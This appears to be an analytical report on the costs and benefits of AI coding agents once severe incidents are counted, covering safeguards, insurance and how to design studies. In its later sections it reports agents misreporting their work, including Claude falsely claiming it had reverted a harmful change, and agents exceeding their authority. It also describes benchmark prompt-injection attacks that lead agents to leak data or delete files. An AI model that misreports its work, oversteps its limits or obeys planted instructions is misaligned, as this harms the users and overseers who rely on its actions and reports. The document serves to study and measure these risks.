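Gains may also have a heavy tail. A cheap experiment with an agent might lead to a product worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and a study of time saved would miss that too. If each firm in the survey example also had a 0.2% yearly chance of a $500 million success, the average result would change from a $0.5 million loss to a $0.5 million gain. About half of all surveys would include neither a disaster nor a success of that size.

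This is a serious objection to counting only rare losses. The evidence for it is weak so far, because Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no increase in total usage. Revenue data on products built with agents would help, particularly for the few most successful ones. Researchers would have to allow for publicity, since companies announce successes and may keep quiet about leaks. A successful product may also take some of its revenue from competitors, in which case society gains less than the firm does.

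### When expected value is the wrong criterion

A firm may reasonably turn down a bet with a positive expected value. Suppose it has $50 million, and using agents gives it a 99% chance of gaining $1 million and a 1% chance of losing $49 million. The expected gain is $0.5 million.

Economists often represent caution about risk with logarithmic utility, under which each doubling of wealth is equally valuable. Losing half one's wealth is then as bad as doubling it is good. For this firm, in millions of dollars:

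```
without agents:  ln(50)                         = 3.912
with agents:     0.99 × ln(51) + 0.01 × ln(1)   = 3.893
```

The firm rejects the bet, which it regards as equivalent to losing about $1 million for certain. A firm with $62 million would accept the same bet, because the worst outcome would leave it with $13 million instead of $1 million.

Logarithmic utility is particularly relevant when a firm repeats a bet and the stakes grow with its wealth. Each year, this bet multiplies the firm's money by 1.02 with a probability of 99% and by 0.02 with a probability of 1%. After 100 years, the mean result is about $135 million, but the median is about $7 million. The 37% of firms that never suffer the loss each end up with about $362 million, and they account for nearly all of the mean.

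Every company runs some risk of bankruptcy, so none strictly follows logarithmic utility, which would rule out any chance of losing everything, however small. A more practical rule is to limit the probability of ruin. If that probability is 1% a year, the chance of at least one ruinous loss over 30 years is 26%, and the directors can decide whether the yearly gain justifies that risk.

Investors may see the risk differently from founders and employees. An investor with small stakes in hundreds of firms can tolerate the failure of any one of them, so expected value is a reasonable guide as long as the failures are independent. A founder or employee has far more to lose from a single bankruptcy. The timing of losses matters to all of them, because a $5 million incident is more dangerous during a recession or a wider cloud outage, when customers are already leaving and lenders are cautious.

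Limited liability works in the opposite direction, because shareholders can't lose more than they have invested. If each firm in the survey example is worth $50 million, a $300 million disaster costs its owners $50 million and leaves the other $250 million to creditors, customers and other victims:

```
owners:     $1,000,000 − 0.5% × $50,000,000   =   +$750,000 a year
outsiders:             − 0.5% × $250,000,000  = −$1,250,000 a year
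together:                                        −$500,000 a year
```

The owners gain from an agent that destroys value overall, and the less their firm is worth, the more of the loss falls on others. Suppliers of agents are often protected too. Xu and colleagues note that suppliers' contracts commonly exclude liability for consequential damages, which leaves those losses with users. Within a firm, delaying managers' bonuses or clawing them back after a disaster might reduce risk-taking, but *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010) shows that these measures don't eliminate the problem for fund managers.

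For some harms to outsiders, even the total expected value for society is a poor guide. A patient whose medical records leak did not agree to the risk, benefits little from the time saved and can't get the privacy back. A hospital could therefore set a maximum acceptable chance of a leak and refuse any agent that exceeds it, even one with a positive expected value in dollars.

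## How do safeguards and insurance change the result?

An agent that loses money in expectation can become worth using if the organisation makes incidents rarer or less severe. Restricting permissions, using test environments and reviewing commands before they run make incidents less frequent. Backups, staged releases and spending limits reduce their severity. Insurance and contract terms mostly move the loss to others, which can change the result for the organisation without changing it for society.

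A safeguard pays when the expected loss it avoids exceeds its cost:

```
expected loss without it − expected loss with it > cost of the safeguard
```

The cost includes any work that the safeguard slows down.

### A backup and a review

Suppose agents complete one million tasks a year and gain $10 on each after ordinary costs. They also cause one expected incident a year, which destroys data worth $20 million, so overall they lose $10 million a year. A backup cuts the loss from an incident to $200,000 when it works, which is 95% of the time:

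```
backup works:   95% × $200,000     =   $190,000
backup fails:    5% × $20,000,000  = $1,000,000
expected loss                      = $1,190,000 a year
```

The backup avoids $18.8 million a year in expected losses. Most of the remaining expected loss comes from cases where the backup fails, so making it more reliable is worth more than restoring data faster. If regular test restores raised its reliability to 99%, the expected loss would fall to $398,000 a year, so the tests would be worth up to $792,000 a year.

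The 95% must be the chance that the backup works after an agent has done damage, which can be lower than its pass rate in routine tests. An agent that can delete the live data may also be able to delete the backup, as happened at PocketOS. If the backup were lost this way in half of all incidents, the expected loss would be about $10.6 million. Jarmak therefore recommends keeping the recovery system outside the agent's reach, and notes that a recovery procedure can pass its test even though it would be destroyed if the credentials it relies on were compromised.

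Now suppose that all the risk lies in the 2% of tasks that touch live data. Reviewing those 20,000 tasks at $5 each costs $100,000 a year, against $5 million for reviewing everything. The table assumes that reviewers prevent 80% of incidents and that the backup costs $300,000 a year:

| Safeguards | Expected loss | Cost of safeguards | Net value of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20 million | $0 | −$10 million |
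| Review of all tasks | $4 million | $5 million | +$1 million |
| Review of risky tasks | $4 million | $100,000 | +$5.9 million |
| Backup | $1.19 million | $300,000 | +$8.5 million |
| Backup and review of risky tasks | $238,000 | $400,000 | +$9.4 million |
| Backup and review of all tasks | $238,000 | $5.3 million | +$4.5 million |

Reviewing everything is worthwhile if the organisation has no other safeguard, but once it has the backup, the review costs more than four times the entire remaining loss.

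Whether review pays also depends on its price. With the backup in place, each risky task has an expected loss of about $60, so a $5 review pays if it prevents more than about one incident in 12. Xu and colleagues assume that an engineer's review costs $80. At that price, reviewing the risky tasks would cost $1.6 million a year and would lose money even if reviewers caught every mistake.

Selective review also requires knowing which tasks are risky. If 10% of the risk lay in the other 98% of tasks, their expected loss would average 12 cents each, still far too little to justify a $5 review. However, a task can become risky partway through, such as when an agent in a test environment finds a credential for a live system. A check that runs whenever an agent requests a destructive command would catch this, while one based on the task's description would not.

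### How reliable is review?

Published evidence gives little basis for the 80% in the example. He and colleagues studied a company where the load per reviewer doubled, but they didn't measure how many dangerous changes reviewers caught before or after.

Reviewers' workload could easily reverse the ranking of the two kinds of review. If a team catches 80% of dangerous actions when it reviews 20,000 tasks but only 30% when it reviews a million, reviewing everything takes 50 times as much work and leaves 3.5 times the loss.

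According to Jarmak, large organisations were already short of reviewers before agents began producing code. Their systems are too large for any reviewer to inspect in full, so reviewers depend on the evidence they are shown and may seem careless when the review tool has hidden what they needed. Jarmak also distinguishes gates, which can stop execution, from advisory reviews, which leave the agent able to run a command the reviewer has rejected.

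Written rules for agents take less work than review. In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied open-source projects that adopted coding agents as their first AI tool. Code complexity rose by 27% in projects that kept instructions or settings for AI tools alongside their code, and by 53% in those that didn't. Teams that write such files may be more disciplined, and the researchers present the result as a hypothesis. The study also measured code quality, not severe incidents. An instruction doesn't remove an agent's access, as Replit's code freeze showed.

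### Pricing individual agent sessions

Xu and colleagues apply the rule for safeguards to individual agent sessions and combine it with insurance. Their unit is the customer-task-trace episode, which consists of one customer, one task, and the trace (the record of what the agent did). They chose this unit because the same database command can be harmless in a test environment and ruinous at a financial firm, so knowing which model was used helps little in judging the risk.

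Each action's score depends on how hard the action is to reverse, how much it could affect, uncertainty, timing, and how clearly the log would show that the agent caused a loss. Irreversibility multiplies the other factors, so reading a file scores zero however much data it contains. The session's score gives extra weight to the most dangerous actions so that a hundred safe steps can't hide one deletion.

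Rules about the customer's assets turn the resulting chance of failure into an expected insurance claim. The premium is

```
premium = (1 + θ) × expected claim + λ × CVaR of the claim + administration
```

Here θ is a general markup, and λ sets how much the insurer charges for the CVaR, the mean claim in the worst 5% of cases. The database update described earlier has an expected loss of $6,453 and a CVaR of about $18,327. With θ at 5%, λ at 0.3 and $50 for administration, the premium is $12,324, almost twice the expected loss.

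Few database updates save that much labour, so a trial run or review would be better than insurance alone. The system could flag this update for review just before the agent changes the live data.

Xu and colleagues consider automation acceptable when

```
expected benefit > premium + cost of controls + remaining risk
```

With insurance, the measure is close to the definition of net productivity, but a premium replaces the insured part of the expected loss. It is limited to agents with a defined role and restricted permissions, because an insurer can't compare the records of agents that might do anything.

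#### The 72% fall in CVaR

The researchers tested ways of choosing which sessions to review on 1,000 real records of coding agents:

| When a session gets a review or other control | Share of sessions | Mean loss in the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | About $11,000 |
| When the agent uses a delete, database or financial command | 25.7% | $5,018 |
| When a panel of AI models recommends it | 51.3% | About $3,100 |
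| When the expected claim avoided exceeds the cost | 18.8% | $3,069 |

The last method reduced CVaR by 72% and needed far fewer interventions than the AI panel. But Xu and colleagues estimated the financial losses rather than observing them. They assigned the records to four invented customer types, with average assets between $2,000 and $250,000, and used rules to calculate what each session might have cost.

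The researchers also assumed how much of the loss an intervention would prevent. If a policy picks the sessions with the largest assigned losses and each intervention removes most of the loss by assumption, CVaR has to fall sharply. The result supports selective review only if the rules identify the dangerous sessions correctly and the reviews work as well as assumed.

Losses in the worst 5% of sessions also averaged only $11,000, an ordinary business cost, so the experiment provides little evidence about $20 million incidents.

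#### How circular is the pricing result?

Xu and colleagues also report that charging every customer the same price gave an average pricing error of $17,700 per session, which their method cut to $569. This result comes from simulated sessions and depends heavily on how the simulation works.

For each session, a computer draws a hidden chance of failure. It generates the scores for the agent's actions by adding random noise to that number and rescaling it. It then multiplies the same hidden number by an average loss to get the "correct" price. The pricing method therefore takes as input a slightly noisy version of the answer, which the single-price method doesn't use.

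Xu and colleagues argue that no information leaks into the price, because the correct price is an expected loss and the method is not given data on whether a session failed. That rules out a leak from session outcomes, but the scores and the correct price still come from the same hidden number.

On the real records, the price and the rules that define the loss both use the session's risk score and the customer's assets. When the researchers set prices for one type of customer using data from the other three, the error was still 69% to 99.6% lower than with a single price. This shows that the rules work consistently across customer types, but not that they match real losses.

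The only test against real outcomes checked whether the method could predict which of 5,000 coding tasks had failed. Given one failed task and one successful one, the method rated the failed task as riskier 63.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and only 54.8% for the session score alone. Failed tasks are also a poor stand-in for losses, since most cost little and an agent can cause damage while completing its task.

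The pricing accuracy is therefore almost no evidence of how well the method would predict actual claims. The framework could still be useful once insurers have real claims data to put into it.

### Can a premium replace the missing loss term?

A firm that can't estimate its expected loss can't accurately replace it by subtracting an insurance premium, because insurance covers only part of the loss and the premium is higher than the expected loss on that part.

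Take the organisation with the backup, whose expected loss is $1.19 million. Suppose it buys a policy with a deductible of $250,000, which it pays itself on each claim, and a limit of $10 million. The insurer expects to spend 60% of its premiums on claims:

```
insurer's expected payments:  5% × $10,000,000    = $500,000
premium:                      $500,000 / 60%      = $833,000

losses below the deductible:  95% × $200,000      = $190,000
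uninsured part of big losses:  5% × $10,000,000   = $500,000
total left with the firm                          = $690,000
```

The correct deduction from the agent's gains is the premium plus the uninsured losses, about $1.52 million. Deducting only the premium would be too little, even though the premium is $333,000 a year more than the insurer expects to pay out. The firm pays that extra amount to halve its worst loss from $20 million to $10 million.

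Insurers charge more than the expected claims, a practice called loading, partly so they can survive years with unusually high claims. In Xu and colleagues' simulation, with the loading parameter λ set to 0.3, premiums covered claims and administration in only 23.8% of trials. Raising λ to 1 increased this to 79.8%, but fewer customers found the insurance worth buying.

Premiums can also differ widely from actual losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* compares loss ratios, the share of premiums that goes to claims, among the 20 largest cyber insurance groups in the US. In 2020, the gap between the quarter of groups with the highest ratios and the quarter with the lowest was 74 percentage points. Part of that gap was probably luck, but the same premium clearly didn't correspond to the same losses at every insurer.

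For AI agents, insurers have relatively few past claims to work from, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes filling the gap with tests of the customer's own system:

```
premium = severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation
          / (1 − profit margin)
```

The system and sector terms adjust for the agent's design and the customer's industry, and accumulation adjusts for losses that hit many customers at once. Testers would estimate the probability by running the agent on realistic tasks, and the worst severity by trying to make it misbehave. These tests could distinguish a careless setup from a careful one, but they can't measure a disaster rate of one in a million without millions of trials. For the rarest losses, the insurer would have to base the premium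 on a guess at the disaster rate, which the firm didn't know either.

The insurer's guess still has some value, since the insurer loses money if it guesses too low. Discounts may be more informative than the premium. Cyber insurers offer up to 25% off for strong security, and nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineering reports. If an insurer gave a similar discount for separate backups, a firm would learn roughly how much the insurer thought the backups reduced claims.

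Insurance can also lower losses if insurers make safeguards a condition of cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites a survey of German businesses in which cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years among insured firms, compared with 250% across the economy. But insurers may also have turned away the least secure firms, which would produce the same pattern. Insurance can increase risk if a firm responds by giving its agents more access. Deductibles limit this by leaving the firm with part of each loss.

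### When one model fails for many customers

Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, and each has a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million because of an agent. The expected total is $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, the total will exceed about $132 million only once in 1,000 years, so the insurer can plan for its losses.

If every loss instead comes from a fault in one model that all the customers use, the expected total is still $100 million. But the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $10 billion in the remaining year. The insurer would need 67 years to collect that much in premiums at $150 million a year. Finding more customers wouldn't help, because each one would add $1 million to the amount owed.

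The problem remains when only a tenth of the risk is shared, since the insurer still faces a year with $10 billion in losses once in 1,000 years. Xu and colleagues prove that an insurer with many customers is at least as likely to be ruined as the shared failure is to happen, unless it holds enough money per customer to pay for one failure.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments. It adds that each offers several models that fail in different ways, and that most application developers keep a second supplier in reserve. Having a second supplier helps during an outage, but it doesn't restore data that an agent has deleted.

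The report recommends that insurers, for now, exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying model. To enforce this exclusion, an insurer would have to show whether the model or the customer's setup caused the loss, which is often impossible without detailed logs.

Policies also need to define what counts as one event. A faulty model might delete 40 databases at one company, at a cost of $200,000 each. A policy with a $250,000 deductible per event would pay $7.75 million if the deletions count as one event, but nothing if they count as 40.

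### What policies cover in late 2026

Until recently, most business insurance policies didn't mention AI and so covered some of the losses it caused by default. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, calls this "silent AI" and compares it with the period when insurers covered hacking without having priced the risk. By one estimate in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was still silent in March 2026.

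The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard forms for US insurers, introduced three optional exclusions in January 2026. They allow insurers to "generally exclude this emerging exposure", in the words of its parent company Verisk (*Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*). All three apply to general liability insurance, which covers claims by other people:

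- Form CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury that arise out of generative AI, as Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports.
- Form CG 40 48, one Insurance Services Office *Exclusion* (2025), covers only personal and advertising injury.
- Form CG 35 08, another Insurance Services Office *Exclusion* (2025), applies to bodily injury and property damage under cover for products and completed work.

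The definition of generative AI includes systems that create code, so it would cover coding agents. Lyons expects disputes over how far "arising out of" extends. For example, an insurer and a customer might disagree about an injury caused by software that an agent had only partly written. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Growing numbers of insurers are nevertheless filing to use the forms, according to a lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal.

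A firm whose agent deletes its own database would more likely claim on a cyber policy. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026) says that cyber or property insurance may cover business interruption involving AI. Claims Journal reports that cyber insurers have mostly been clarifying their policies instead of excluding AI. The insurer QBE, for instance, still covers an AI-related event if it leads to a conventional cyber incident.

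Most cyber policies are written to cover security events, such as unauthorised access, so they may not cover an agent that deletes data using access its owner gave it. If an agent working as designed makes a costly decision, some insurers may treat that as a non-cyber event. Insurers are also discussing exclusions for failures of a single model that affect many organisations.

Armilla, Munich Re and AXA XL sell insurance specifically for AI risks, such as a model performing badly or giving false information. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that the highest limits for standalone AI policies are $50 million, and describes the products as expensive, scarce and often narrow. That limit would be enough for the $20 million incident in the example, but not for a loss the size of Knight Capital's.

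The report argues that insurers could offer coverage limits in the billions by 2030 if they share incident data, agree on safety standards and contract wording, and model catastrophes together. It predicts that losses above the low tens of billions will need government support. Its lead author works for a company that underwrites AI risk, so he has an interest in the market's growth.

Suppliers' contracts commonly exclude consequential damages, such as lost business. If the insurance also excludes failures of the underlying model, the customer could bear nearly all of a $20 million loss from a faulty update, and the premium would not reflect that cost.

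## How could a productivity study include severe incidents?

Firms and insurers know little about severe incidents partly because productivity studies don't record them. Researchers could measure ordinary gains and severe losses together by randomising access to agents, logging every severe incident and counting the tasks that could have caused one. Even a large study would probably include only a few severe incidents, so researchers would have to combine its results with other evidence. Banks, drug regulators and the driverless-car company Waymo already use parts of this approach.

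### Designing the study

Researchers should randomise whole teams to measure the ordinary gain. Developers on a team often share a database, and if one person's agent deletes it, colleagues working without agents lose time too. Comparing developers with and without agents on the same team would then miss part of the damage.

METR found that many developers now refuse to work without agents. A staggered rollout is easier for them to accept, because every team eventually gets agents and only the date is randomised. The comparison ends when the last team gets them, so the dates have to be far enough apart for delayed harm to appear. Where everyone already has agents, researchers can randomise the next increase in autonomy, such as letting agents work unattended. This measures the effect of the extra autonomy, not of agents as a whole. METR has also suggested shorter, better-paid experiments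 and experiments in which it sets the tasks. Both would reduce selective participation, but they would include very little of the work that puts live systems at risk.

Before the study starts, the researchers should define a severe incident, for example as one that costs all parties a combined $1 million or more. They should list the losses that count, such as destroyed data, outages, leaks, runaway bills and legal claims. The definition shouldn't have an upper limit. Waymo's *Safety Impact*, the company's public comparison of its cars with human drivers, uses the category "serious injury or worse". If it counted only serious injuries, a change that turned some of those injuries into deaths would look like an improvement.

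A productivity study needs a category for cases that cannot be judged, since an agent that wipes a computer may also wipe the log of its actions. *AgentS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2026), a safety test for AI agents, marks a run as inconclusive when its records are too incomplete for a verdict.

Researchers also can't rely on the agent's account when they compile the log, because the agent misreported its work in 22.6% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues collected. Al Hasan and Biswas describe a developer who told Claude to add code to a live web service without modifying any existing code. Claude changed a configuration file, which stopped the system from starting, and then falsely reported that it had reverted the change.

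For each task, the log should record:

- the type of task
- which systems the agent could read or change
- the model version and the harness, which is the software that gives a model its tools and permissions
- which actions the agent took without approval.

Existing data often lack these details. Al Hasan and Biswas couldn't separate failures by model version because many public reports omit it. Of Tang and colleagues' 20,574 sessions, 9,114 have no record of which agent was used.

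Follow-up should last at least a year, because some harm takes months to surface, as the Azure bill did. Recent tasks have had less time to cause visible harm, so researchers should compare agent and non-agent work of the same age.

Researchers also need to ask other teams and customers what each incident cost them. Driverless-car researchers can use insurance claims for this. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the overall driving population, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Claims would be less useful for software, because contracts often stop customers from claiming for lost business. Refunds, support requests and customer surveys could provide some of the missing data.

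### Comparing agents with people fairly

The researchers need the same records for work without agents, and comparing the two can take a lot of adjustment. Waymo, for example, compares its cars' crashes with those human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had about three crashes with serious injury or worse, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers.

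Location matters a great deal, because human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo therefore weights the human rate by where its own cars drive. A study of coding agents would have to weight the human incident rate by the tasks that agents do. The following example uses invented rates:

| | Routine tasks | Database tasks | Incidents per million tasks |
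|---|---|---|---|
| Human incident rate per million | 1 | 20 | |
| People's mix of work | 80% | 20% | 4.8 |
| Agents' mix of work, at human rates | 95% | 5% | 1.95 |

Suppose agents cause 3 incidents per million tasks, and people doing the same mix of work would cause 1.95. The agents are then about 50% more dangerous than people at that work, even though their rate is below people's overall average of 4.8.

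Waymo also adjusts the human injury-crash rate upward, because an estimated 32% of these crashes are not reported to the police. The reporting gap could be larger in software, because an agent's tools can log every command, while an engineer who deletes the wrong table may restore it without telling anyone. Researchers should therefore search for outages and missing data in the same way in both groups, and only then determine whether a person or an agent did the work.

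Researchers also need to use the same unit for both groups. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. Comparing the first figure for people with the second for driverless cars would make the cars look twice as dangerous. The same error could occur with software if researchers counted each incident once for people but once for every agent involved.

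Waymo has an interest in a favourable result, but its figures come from crash reports that a US regulator requires, and anyone can download the data. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, which covers 56.7 million miles, also found fewer serious crashes. Even with 271.3 million miles, Waymo says it can't yet draw a statistical conclusion about deaths alone.

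The comparison doesn't fully carry over to coding agents. Accidental database deletions have no equivalent of police crash records, and tasks are a much less uniform unit than miles. A faulty software update can also harm every customer at once, while a road crash usually harms only a few people.

### Pooling incidents

When severe events are too rare for one study to capture, organisations can share their records. Ten financial institutions founded ORX in 2002 to exchange loss data securely and anonymously, according to Risk.net's profile *ORX*. Its first report covered 63,554 events, and membership had grown to 36 institutions within five years (*ORX report rounds up loss events for members*). ORX's *Banking Operational Risk Loss Data Summary Report 2026* (2026) draws on data from 79 banks and a database of 1,292,110 events with gross losses of €674 billion. Total losses fell to a five-year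 low in 2025, but the severity of technology and infrastructure failures nearly tripled. One bank would probably have too few records to reliably show such a change.

ORX members have to classify losses in the same way. ORX's *Setting the standards for reporting operational risk losses across the financial sector* (2025) describes a common set of definitions and categories, which non-members can also use. A register for coding agents could copy these standards and ORX's anonymous exchange of loss data. It would also have to record customers' losses and, to calculate an incident rate, the number of tasks at every member, including members that had no incidents.

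Drug regulators have long worked with reports of side effects that lack a denominator, the number of people who took the drug. Trials before approval usually include too few patients to reveal rare side effects, so doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected reactions after a drug goes on sale. In 1999, US health officials suspended use of a rotavirus vaccine after 15 reports of a bowel obstruction in vaccinated infants. Later studies estimated the risk at roughly 1 in 10,000.

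One way to find a warning in such reports is to compare proportions:

```
reporting ratio = share of this product's reports that describe the harm
                  / share of other products' reports that describe it
```

Suppose 60 of 300 reports about one coding agent (20%) concern deleted data, compared with 100 of 2,000 reports about other agents (5%). The first agent's share is four times as high. It may delete data unusually often, or its maker may have fixed most of its other faults, which would raise deletion's share of the reports even if deletions didn't increase. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares driverless and human-driven cars by their mix of crash types. This method needs no mileage data, but, as with the deletion reports, a difference in mix doesn't show which group crashes more often.

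Regulators can check a suspicious ratio against health records, which show how many people took a drug and what happened to them. Researchers could do the same with agents if companies kept the exposure logs described above. Until they do, a register can help researchers spot possible problems quickly, but publicity can distort its contents and firms can leave out their worst failures.

### Counting near misses

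Minor incidents happen more often than severe ones, so a study can measure them sooner. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reports that 6.1 million miles were enough to detect moderate to large differences in the frequency of low-severity crashes. To estimate severe incidents from near misses, researchers multiply two numbers:

```
severe incident rate = near-miss rate × chance that a near miss becomes severe
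```

The second number depends on the kind of near miss. Tang and colleagues' percentages give these counts for episodes in which an agent damaged something:

| What the agent damaged | Easily reversed | Hard to reverse | Share hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code or the current task | 1,039 | 1 | 0.1% |
| The state of the project | 250 | 4 | 1.6% |
| The computer's setup | 28 | 1 | 3.4% |
| Outside systems | 44 | 5 | 10.2% |

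Damage to outside systems was about 100 times as likely to be hard to reverse as damage to code. The hard-to-reverse counts are very small and the severity labels are unreliable, but a difference that large is unlikely to be entirely due to chance.

A total count of near misses could therefore mislead. If a new model halved the damage to code but increased damage to outside systems by 50%, easily reversed damage would fall by 37%, but the expected number of hard-to-reverse cases would rise from 11 to 13, assuming the same shares as in the table.

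Tang and colleagues found that problems per developer message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but violations of developers' explicit constraints made up a growing share of those that remained. Most of the 11 hard-to-reverse cases involved an agent exceeding its authority. The growing share doesn't show that constraint violations became more frequent, because the overall problem rate fell. Researchers should therefore track the rate of these violations separately.

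Commands that a permission system blocks are also useful near misses. But a stricter system will block more commands, so its near-miss count can rise even as it makes the organisation safer.

### Testing agents on risky tasks

Researchers can create dangerous situations in a simulated environment instead of waiting for them to happen. Zhou and colleagues made 328 risky versions of 76 ordinary workplace tasks. In each version, a simulated attacker planted an instruction somewhere such as an uploaded file, a web page or the agent's stored memory. An agent that followed it might leak data or delete files. The researchers ran every version once with each of 20 combinations of harness and model, for a total of 6,560 runs.

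The agents acted unsafely in 4,461 runs, or 68.0%. They still completed the task in 4,344 of those runs, so a study that checked only whether the agents finished the task would have counted nearly all of the unsafe runs as successes.

The 68.0% is not the rate at which agents cause incidents in real work. Every run contained a planted attack, whereas most ordinary tasks presumably contain none. An attempt at a prohibited action counted as unsafe even if it did no damage, and all the data at risk were synthetic or controlled. The average also gives each of the 20 combinations equal weight, however many people use it. To get a production rate for this type of attack, researchers would need two more numbers:

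```
severe incidents per task = share of tasks containing such an attack
                            × chance that the agent acts unsafely (0.68)
                            × chance that the unsafe act causes a severe loss
```

If 1 task in 10,000 contains an attack and 1 unsafe act in 1,000 causes a severe loss, about 1 task in 15 million results in a severe loss. If both figures are 1 in 100, about 1 task in 15,000 does. The same benchmark result is therefore compatible with production rates that differ by a factor of 1,000.

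*SABER* (2026), another benchmark, includes a scenario with harmless requests and no attacker, and agents caused harm in 68.3% of the valid runs. That is strong evidence that agents can behave dangerously without an attacker, but a benchmark built around hazards can't measure how often those hazards arise in ordinary work.

Benchmarks are more useful for comparing setups. *V3AST-Bench* (2026) tested 51 combinations of models and harnesses on 212 risky tasks and found that agents of similar competence differed markedly in safety. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, none of the four harnesses was safest with all five models. A firm should therefore test the combination it plans to use.

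If researchers know how often each hazard occurs in real work, they can convert test results into a production incident rate using importance sampling. They test rare, dangerous conditions much more often than these occur naturally, then give each result proportionally less weight. Suppose a partial cloud failure affects 1 in 100,000 real tasks, but researchers include it in half of their tests, and the agent destroys data in 5% of the tests that include it. Such failures therefore add 5% of 1 in 100,000, or 1 in 2 million, to the production incident rate per task.

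*Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) used this method to estimate a simulated car's crash rate in about 4,000 miles instead of 47 million. The estimate relied on a large database of natural driving, and no equivalent exists for coding agents. The method also leaves out any hazard that nobody thought to simulate.

### Asking experts about specific scenarios

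Where even tests are impractical, engineers can estimate the chance of each step towards a disaster. Breaking the scenario into steps makes it easier to see which estimate matters most:

```
agent obtains access to live data:         1 in 1,000 tasks
it then issues a destructive command:      1 in 500
the approval check fails to stop it:       1 in 5
the backup fails:                          1 in 20
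all four:                                  1 in 50 million tasks
```

The experts should give their ranges independently before discussing them, so that the most senior person's guess doesn't sway everyone else's. Researchers can also ask the experts questions with known answers and give more weight to those whose ranges on these questions are accurate.

The result is still a judgement, and the steps may not be independent. If an agent with access to live data can usually reach the backup too, the backup might fail half the time, which would raise the chance of disaster to 1 in 5 million. Real incidents can help experts notice such links. ORX lists scenario development as one use of its pooled loss data.

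### Combining the evidence

Researchers can combine this outside evidence with a study's own count of incidents by the same Bayesian updating that banks can use for loss frequency, with tasks in place of years. The starting estimate, or prior, is a Gamma distribution, whose shape and exposure work like a number of earlier incidents and earlier tasks. Suppose the prior has a shape of 0.5 and an exposure of one million tasks, and the study records one severe incident in three million tasks:

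```
(0.5 + 1) / (1 million + 3 million) = 3.75 per ten million tasks
```

The 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 11.7 per ten million. If the study had recorded no incident, the estimate would have been 1.25, so a single incident triples it.

The choice of prior has a similarly large effect. The last column assumes that an incident costs $10 million on average:

| Prior shape | Prior exposure | Estimate per ten million tasks | Expected loss per task |
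|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 million | 1.15 | $1.15 |
| 0.5 | 1 million | 3.75 | $3.75 |
| 5 | 1 million | 15 | $15 |

If agents gain $10 per task after ordinary costs, they are worth using under the first two priors but not the third. Researchers should therefore choose the prior before they see the results, explain where it came from and publish the estimate under several alternatives. They should not put a benchmark's failure rate directly into the prior. Counting Zhou and colleagues' runs as 4,461 incidents in 6,560 ordinary tasks would outweigh the data from three million real tasks and raise the estimate above 1 incident per 1,000 tasks.

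### Cost, confidentiality and obsolescence

Software can record most of the fields, even for millions of tasks. People need to investigate only the severe incidents and a random sample of other tasks. If reviewers examined a random 3,000 of three million tasks and found that 2% gave the agent access to live data, they would estimate that about 60,000 tasks did so overall, with a 95% interval of 45,000 to 75,000. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take 500 hours.

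Software that searches the logs for incidents needs a separate test on known incidents. In an example by Jarmak, 2% of items are defective, so a sample of 100 with the same defect rate contains only two defective items. Missing one of them changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

Companies may also fear that shared records will embarrass them or be used in a lawsuit. ORX's growth suggests that competitors will share data on their losses if the exchange is anonymous. Tang and colleagues published their labels and session data without the raw conversations, which companies could also do. Neither approach fully protects a company whose loss is so large that outsiders can guess its name. Such losses matter most for the estimate, so voluntary sharing may not be enough. Regulators could require reports, as they do for driverless cars, or insurers could make them a condition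 of cover.

Obsolescence is the hardest objection to answer, since a model may be out of date before the study ends. Waymo pools crashes from all its software releases because splitting them would leave too few miles for each, and it relies on a separate safety review before each release. Researchers studying agents could also pool versions but give old data less weight. If they counted the study's one incident and three million tasks at a tenth of their value, the estimate would become

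```
(0.5 + 0.1) / (1 million + 0.3 million) = 4.6 per ten million tasks
```

The estimate changes little, but the 95% upper bound rises from about 10 to 17 per ten million. The choice of a tenth is a judgement, but researchers can inform it by running both versions on the same risky tasks. Data on what incidents cost may stay useful for longer, because the loss from a deleted database doesn't depend on which model deleted it.

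### How to report the results

Suppose a group of firms records one severe incident in three million tasks with agents and none in one million comparable tasks without them. If both groups are given the prior with a shape of 0.5 and an exposure of one million tasks, the estimated rates are 3.75 incidents per ten million tasks with agents and 2.5 without them, so agents add an estimated 1.25. A single incident in the tasks without agents would have raised the estimate for that group to 7.5 and made agents look safer.

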